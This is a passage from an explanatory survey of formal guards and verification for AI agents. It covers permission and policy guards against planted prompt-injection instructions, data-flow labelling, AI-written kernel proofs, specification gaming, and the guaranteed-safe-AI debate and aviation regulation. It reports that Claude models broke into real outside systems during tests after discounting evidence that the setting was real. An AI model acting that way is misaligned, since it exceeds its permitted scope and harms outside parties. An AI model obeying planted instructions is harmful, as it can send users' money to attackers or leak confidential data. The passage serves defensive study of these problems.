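The email may turn out to ask for a summary on Slack, a messaging service, so the list of permitted calls has to change as the agent learns more. The model proposes each change, and by then it may have read a stranger's instructions. Progent therefore has an SMT solver search for a call that the new list would permit and the old one would not. Suppose the old list permits payments of up to $100. If the new limit is $50, no such call exists and the change takes effect at once. If the new limit is $200, the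 solver finds one, such as a payment of $150, and the change needs approval. Without approval, the model can shrink the set of permitted calls but cannot add to it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Attacks using these instructions succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many of its real tasks either way. The researchers approved every expansion automatically, which is the least careful setting. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so a human reviewer would have had few to check.

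The guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest and that nobody approves a bad expansion. It doesn't show that the first list was right.

### Compiling a company's written policy

Many organisations already have a written policy for their staff. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) converts such a policy into guards once, in advance. A language model matches each sentence of the policy to a condition from a fixed list, and ordinary code checks the result. One rule for a bank permits payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. The guard takes its facts from tool results and the user's messages, so the model's claim that the user has approved a payment has no effect.

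Many of the model's draft rules would not have worked. For example, it turned the sentence "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer. No conversation could have got past the start. NOMOS compares each rule with the list of tools and removes such conflicts. These checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% for a shop. But they examine one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other.

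Yu and colleagues tested the guards on simulated customer-service tasks, using separate, hand-written rules to count violations:

| | Airline, without → with guard | Shop, without → with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to bookings or orders that broke the policy | 66.3% → 2.6% | 30.8% → 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% → 47.6% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without breaking the policy | 32.4% → 47.6% | 41.0% → 47.8% |

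The differences in the middle row could be due to chance. The airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed no fewer tasks, because most of its earlier changes had broken the policy. In the shop, just over half of the remaining violations concerned two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules. Each check takes microseconds and needs no language model.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, none of 288 runs with planted instructions sent money to the attacker's account. Without planted instructions, the share of tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the same tasks with the same small model, planted instructions succeeded in 5.6% of runs and task completion fell to 62.5%.

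In other AgentDojo settings, the NOMOS guard lowered task completion by up to 76 percentage points. Many of those tasks require the agent to act on an address or account number found in a document, and the rule can't distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) warns that developers may switch off protections that make an agent much less useful.

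### Following data through a script

A call can be safe or unsafe depending on where its data came from. CaMeL, a system from 2025, derives the agent's plan from the user's request and tracks data so that outside text can't change the plan. Shi and colleagues point out that this means rebuilding the agent. Yu and colleagues report that 77% of tasks were completed with CaMeL's main version, compared with 84% without CaMeL.

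Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, track data for agents that run arbitrary commands. Suppose a company's server list is confidential, and an agent takes three steps:

1. It uploads report.txt to a public website.
2. It copies the server list into report.txt.
3. It uploads report.txt again, with the same command as in step 1.

A guard that looks only at the command must treat steps 1 and 3 alike. Tether gives every file a label, such as Public or Sensitive, and allows only Public files to be uploaded. Copying a file copies its label, so report.txt becomes Sensitive in step 2 and Tether blocks step 3. If a script combines several files, the result gets the strictest of their labels.

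To find out what a script does, Tether runs it in a disposable copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It translates the record into eleven kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload. This gives rules a fixed vocabulary of actions to refer to, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) identifies as missing from most agents. Tether keeps the script's changes if the policy permits every action and discards them otherwise.

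If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data flowed from the first to the second, without working out what the script computes. This over-approximation causes false alarms. Among the runs that Tether could fully trace, it stopped 2.3% of the harmless ones on one set of coding tasks and 5.0% on another.

Because designers write the policy in Lean, they can prove, for example, that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, lets the agent read a secret. The proof assumes that the record of actions is complete. Sistla and colleagues tested the recording code with randomly generated file operations but did not prove it correct. They also have to trust the operating system.

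A verified policy can still receive wrong inputs. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy as a Python function, together with conditions on its inputs and results. A program verifier then proves that whenever the input conditions hold, the result conditions do too. For a hospital's question-answering agent, the function might permit a question only if the user's role gives access to every database the answer requires. But at run time, a language model reads the question and lists those databases. If it leaves one out, the function may approve a forbidden question even though the proof about the function is correct.

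### Requirements a checker can decide

All these guards need conditions that a program can evaluate. Requirements for a customer-service agent vary in how well they fit:

| Requirement | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Never pay an unlisted account | Comparing the account number with the list |
| Never change a basic-economy booking | Looking up the booking |
| Get the customer's approval before a change | A record of approvals, and a decision on whether one "yes" can cover several changes |
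| Describe the change before asking for approval | Someone reading the message |
| Never mislead a customer | A judgement about what the customer will believe |

The last requirement is the hardest because every sentence in a message can be true and the message can still mislead. Neither Progent nor NOMOS covers what the agent tells people. A designer can move part of the requirement into code, for example by having the program insert the refund amount from the database, but the model still writes the rest of the message.

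Using another language model as the judge introduces other errors. Yu and colleagues had one review about 160 of the agents' changes against the same clauses as their rule-based checker, and the two disagreed on 77. The judge was wrong in 30 of these, according to the records. For example, it treated a booking made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour cancellation window. The checker was wrong in three. Another 43 depended on how to interpret the policy, most often on whether one "yes" covers several changes. If it does, the unguarded airline agent's violation rate is 36.8% instead of 66.3%.

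### AI-written proofs of ordinary software

The guard is only as reliable as its own code and the operating system it runs on. Proofs about such code used to take too much work for most projects. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, cites the seL4 kernel, whose 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years to verify, or about half a person-day per line.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified another kernel, xv6, in 102 days. Xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, and AI coding agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof. Even if both researchers worked every day, they spent about 0.03 person-days per line of code, a sixteenth of the figure for seL4. The comparison is rough because the two projects proved different theorems and the xv6 figure leaves out the cost of running the agents. The xv6 proof covers the compiled machine code running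 on several processors at once. It doesn't show that programs keep making progress, or that one program's data can't leak to another.

The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. It also made updates easier to verify. When the researchers changed the kernel's code, an agent repaired the proofs within hours.

People still had to decide what to prove and how to organise it. The agents were good at completing a proof once they had a clear statement, but they were poor at inventing useful abstractions and sometimes spent days adding theorems without getting closer to the goal. The researchers' instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. Late in the project, the researchers learned from an agent's notes that their theorem about recovery from crashes was empty, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart.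 The proof checker had accepted the proof because it was valid under that assumption.

Aria shows how far proof writing can be automated when the theorem statements already exist. Kan and colleagues used it, without expert help, to prove all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about concurrent programs, and 217 theorems about parts of Rust's standard library. People had already published proofs of these theorems, which the model may have seen in training, but Aria also attempted 72 theorems that nobody had yet carried over to the Lean version of Iris, and it proved them all. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs of more than thirty ordinary algorithms, which an AI agent wrote with human review.

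*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that a proof the size of seL4's has 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals, which at $12.60 each would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million in model fees. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a prover that reduces costs by choosing which goals to work on and how much to spend on each. It cost up to 30.9% less than the strongest alternative and solved up to 100% of the problems on two of five benchmarks.

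### The unverified model inside

These advances could make it practical to verify an agent's loop, its guards, its policy and the operating system that isolates it, but they don't by themselves prove anything about the model's weights. Unlike a kernel's code, the weights don't divide into parts with known purposes, and nobody has a formal statement of what they should compute. An AI prover can search for a proof faster than a person, but someone must first state the theorem, and the proof may have to cover more cases than any computer can check.

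A bank's agent with a fully verified guard would never pay an unlisted account. It could still pay the wrong listed account, or tell a customer that a payment had failed when it had gone through.

The xv6 theorem has the same limit for any untrusted program. A user can run one in a sandbox, which blocks certain requests to the kernel. The theorem guarantees that the program can't corrupt the kernel or change any file, except through files already open to it. It doesn't limit what the program displays on the screen, which could include a convincing imitation of the system's own prompt.

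## When the requirement or the environment model is wrong

An agent with a correct proof can still fail because the assumption φ about its environment is false or because the requirement ψ permits behaviour that nobody wanted. A faster or more reliable verifier would not fix either problem.

### One slip of the brakes

At d = 3 with v = 3, the cart's guard permits only braking. If the brakes work every second, the cart stops exactly at the wall. If they slip even once, it reaches d = 0 still moving at speed 3 and goes through the wall, as in the earlier wet-floor example. The proof is valid, but it relies on the assumption that braking always lowers the speed by 1, which was false during the second when the brakes slipped.

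The designer can choose a weaker assumption. Each slip makes the cart travel for an extra second at its current speed, so slips cost most at the start of a stop, when the cart is fastest. To survive k slips during one stop, a cart at speed v needs

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2 + k·v

The table applies this to a cart at speed 3 that has exactly the distance it needs and brakes every second. The last column gives the cart's chance of hitting the wall if each attempt to brake fails independently with probability 0.1.

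| Slips allowed for | Distance needed | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 27% |
| 1 | 6 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.4% |

The cart in the first row has a valid safety proof and crashes more than a quarter of the time. The carts in the other rows do much better, but only if slips are independent. On a patch of ice, slips would happen together, and three consecutive slips would crash even the cart in the last row. No finite distance is enough for every possible number of slips, so the proof always needs some assumption about the brakes.

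### A vacuum cleaner that meets its target

Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gives the example of a vacuum cleaner whose score is the amount of dirt it collects. It can raise its score by dumping the dirt on the floor and collecting it again.

The same thing can happen with a formal requirement, such as "collect at least 100 grams of dirt every hour". In a room that contains only 10 grams, the machine can comply only by collecting the same dirt ten times. A verifier would correctly prove that the dumping machine meets the requirement, and would find a counterexample for a machine that cleaned the room once and stopped.

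Russell and Norvig advise designers to measure the result they want, such as a clean floor, rather than the activity they expect to produce it. This helps, but the details are still easy to get wrong. The requirement "the floor is clean at the end of every hour" allows the machine to dump dirt during the hour. "The amount of dirt on the floor never increases" is violated when somebody drops a biscuit, and "the machine never releases dirt" prevents it from emptying itself into a bin.

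A wrong requirement can be harder to notice than a false assumption. If the cart's brakes slip, a monitor can detect that its speed differs from the prediction. But the vacuum cleaner may do exactly what the model predicts when it dumps its dirt, and every check of ψ passes, so a person has to see the behaviour and object to it. Designers can do some of this in advance by generating runs that satisfy the requirement and looking for unacceptable ones. They can also test the requirement on an agent that does nothing, which can reveal that a parked cart satisfies a safety requirement. These checks cannot show that a requirement is right, because that means comparing it with what people want, and nobody has a complete written account of that.

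### No formula for a pedestrian

The cart's requirement is easy to write because the wall is at d = 0. For a car with a camera, the requirement might be that it brakes whenever there is a pedestrian ahead. To verify the network that reads the camera, someone has to define the set of images that show a pedestrian. An image is a list of brightness values, and nobody knows a formula that is true of such a list exactly when it shows a pedestrian. (Anyone who had the formula could use it in the car instead of the network.)

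People can label individual images, though, so most proofs cover small changes to labelled examples. Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has brightness 40 out of 255, and the pale wall behind it has brightness 200. If the pedestrian moves sideways by one pixel, values at the edge of the coat change by 160. A proof that covers changes of up to 2 does not cover this new image, although any person would label it the same way.

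Enlarging the region to include the one-pixel step doesn't help, because the region then also includes blank images. If every value may change by up to 80, the coat can brighten to 120 and the wall can darken to 120, and the pedestrian disappears. The network shouldn't give every image in that region the same label, so the requirement is now wrong.

The other approach, described earlier, replaces the camera with a generative model, so the proof covers only the images this model can produce. Either way, the theorem is about a mathematical substitute for "pedestrian", and the evidence that the substitute is good enough comes from samples.

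### Allowing for what the model leaves out

One partial remedy is to prove safety for a whole range of models, called an uncertainty set, as in the earlier allowance for k slips. The proof still assumes that the real world stays inside the set. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater robot that follows pipes or cables through currents its designers can predict only in part. The project includes techniques that compute reachable states during the mission to account for this uncertainty. Recent measurements can justify a smaller uncertainty set than one chosen in advance, provided the current doesn't change much before the next computation.

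Conformal prediction chooses the size of the range from data. For a camera that estimates the cart's distance from the wall, it works like this:

1. Collect 99 images for which someone has measured the true distance.
2. Record the size of the camera's error on each image.
3. Sort the errors and take the 95th smallest as the bound e.

If a new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the camera's error on it is at most e with probability at least 95%. This bound holds for any network, so it doesn't require analysing the weights.

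But a 5% failure rate is too high for a cart that makes a decision every second. The simplest way to keep the total chance of exceeding the bound below 1% over 1,000 decisions is to allow each decision a chance of 0.00001. That requires at least 99,999 measured images, and e is then the largest error among them. The guarantee also assumes that the new images resemble the old ones in a precise statistical sense. Fog can break this assumption, and so can the agent, because a cart that learns to drive faster will see the wall from different positions and at different speeds.

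Run-time checks, such as the mismatch monitors described earlier, need a detectable sign that something is wrong and enough time to respond. They work well with a safety margin. Suppose the cart keeps enough distance for one slip and stops for inspection whenever a slip occurs. The designer then only has to assume that the brakes won't slip again before the cart stops, rather than that they slip at most once in the cart's life.

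In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that the setting was simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The models had no safety proof, but a proof that assumed an isolated test network would also have failed, because attacks that are harmless in a simulation can do damage outside it.

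### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from carts and cruise controllers to the most powerful AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and a group of co-authors that includes Russell and Tegmark propose a framework with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
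- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

These correspond to φ, ψ and the proof that connects them. The guarantee can be a probability, such as an upper limit on the chance of a given harm.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that this kind of proof is the only reliable way to control an AI far more capable than people. Such an AI might outwit any human inspector, but it can't do what is mathematically impossible. People could also let the AI find the proof, because a proof is much easier to check than to find. They would need to trust only the checker and the statement of the theorem.

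Critics such as Andrew Dickson (2024) mainly attack the world model. Physics, chemistry and biology lack a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive strong guarantees, and social systems are harder still. Even with the right rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting state. If errors in a system double every second, an uncertainty of one millimetre grows to about a metre in ten seconds and a kilometre in twenty, so a prediction that must cover every possibility soon becomes too broad to be useful.

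In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection about biology. Researchers still don't know what much of human RNA does, and he considers the necessary modelling far beyond the state of the art. He favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't regard it as a substitute for other work on AI safety. He also thinks that building only verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

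Defenders of the framework can reply that a world model can be vague or incomplete in other ways as long as it includes everything that might happen, as it does when it allows for slipping brakes. A guard can also avoid the hardest modelling. For instance, a machine that makes DNA could accept only sequences on an approved list. Proving that it never makes anything else would require no biology, although people would need biology to decide what belongs on the list.

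This reply is convincing when a short list or a physical barrier is enough. It is much weaker for an agent that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts, where harm depends on how people respond. A model that allowed every possible response would include disastrous responses to almost any advice, so the proof would fail unless the agent said nothing.

Omohundro replies to the critics that past experience with formal methods is a poor guide. He accepts that their limited use so far is some evidence of difficulty, but expects AI systems to become much better at mathematics and attackers to become much more powerful. The first prediction has held up well, as the AI-written proofs of the xv6 kernel show. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't address the critics' main objection, which is about the assumptions. An AI could help write those too, but people would then have to judge whether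 a very large model, written by a system they don't fully trust, describes the real world.

### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It started in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks the proofs.

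In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI systems for the programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple as saying that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

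By May 2026, Nora Ammann had taken over as director. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. As proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them. Some of the funding is for tools that help people examine these, including monitors that compare observations with the environment model and tools that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions. The programme also has to consider whose preferences a specification should reflect, since people disagree about acceptable risks.

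According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, by the end of 2026 ARIA had dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, though the existing projects will run to completion. In one of these, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects on topics ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code in Android devices. The programme is due to end in 2027.

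ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to model physical systems, so the change doesn't settle the dispute. But the programme will now demonstrate its methods first on software and hardware, which people designed and can describe precisely. The critics object least to this use of verification. The programme will do less than ARIA originally planned to test the harder claim that AI can safely run something like a power grid under a quantitative guarantee.

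### Proof as one part of a safety case

Ammann also points out that a proof is useful only if other people, such as regulators, are willing to rely on it. Regulators usually want to know whether a whole system is safe enough, and a theorem answers only part of that question. Engineers often combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For the cart, it might include:

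| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The guard keeps d ≥ 0 if the equations hold | Proof |
| The brakes work when the guard needs them | Repeated braking tests and regular inspection |
| The distance reading is never off by more than e | Comparison with measured distances |
| The cart stops if its brakes or sensors behave unexpectedly | Tests with deliberately introduced faults |
| Never passing through the wall is the right requirement | Review by the people who work near the cart |

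The proof settles the first row, no matter how many situations that row covers. The evidence for the second row might be thousands of stops without a slip, subject to the statistical limits described earlier. A stronger proof of the first row does not make up for a lack of good evidence for the last row.

Paul, Prince and colleagues, in a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), apply a similar approach to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. They organise the argument around three "Overarching Properties". Intent means that the stated requirements capture what people want. Correctness means that the system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions, and innocuity means that anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm. Formal verification mostly contributes to correctness, so it does little to prevent failures of intent like the vacuum cleaner's.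 NASA (2024) likewise treats formal methods as one kind of evidence among several for learned components in aircraft.

### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation is a useful test of what regulators will accept because its rules for conventional software are strict and well established. Those rules rely on tracing each piece of code to a requirement and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that neither method works for a neural network. Individual weights don't correspond to requirements, and every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

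The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its main guidance on machine learning in March 2024. EASA expects developers to test the trained network on separate data, against each requirement, and in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. They must also test it on inputs outside its intended range and on inputs chosen to mislead it. EASA calls formal methods promising for showing robustness, but considers them limited to "local evaluations" given current research. One use it suggests is finding misleading inputs to add to the training data.

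Developers usually convert a trained network to run on aircraft hardware, which may use different arithmetic, and they have to show that the conversion preserved the network's important properties. EASA expects formal methods or similar techniques to be *necessary* for this narrower task. It doesn't require defining a pedestrian, because the original network provides an exact standard for comparison.

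The same guidance asks for a limit on how much worse a network may perform on new data than on its training data. The standard bound it quotes is

√((D·ln(2N/D) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

Here N is the number of training examples, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and D measures how many different patterns the type of network can fit. With D = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.23, so a network with no errors in training could still be wrong on about 23% of new cases. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and points to large test sets instead. A million independent test examples, not used in training, would estimate the error rate to within about 0.15 percentage points at the same confidence. The error rate is an average over the conditions in the test set, so it can't rule out a rare failure that matters.

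During operation, the system must also monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions under which the developer has shown it works. This monitoring checks part of φ at run time.

The guidance leaves out the most demanding uses. Aviation grades software by the possible effects of its failure, from level A (catastrophic) down through level D (minor). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept machine learning only below levels A and B, and only if training finishes before deployment. The FAA also intends to start with networks that stay fixed after deployment, so both agencies are putting off the problem of agents that change in use.

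Early projects have been modest. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that maintenance staff use on the ground to estimate how long a mechanical bearing will last. The project showed that the methods could check robustness and intended behaviour, but the partners concluded that the tools had to scale better. The FAA has agreed with Collins on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It is a level D system, and the pilot makes the decision. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the evidence as documentation of the network's design, intended conditions and training data, plus test results, and don't mention a formal proof.

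The two agencies hope to rely on a common industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and only up to level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The FAA is concerned that the standard focuses more on how developers build a network than on evaluating the finished product. Publication was due in June 2026, but in early December EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

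In Europe, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. Comments closed in August. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the agency was moving towards specific requirements for each area of aviation.

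At the end of 2026, a developer who wanted to certify an aircraft controller trained by reinforcement learning would find draft guidance but no finished standard. The committee behind ED-324 plans to publish a report in June 2027 on what that standard lacks for such systems.
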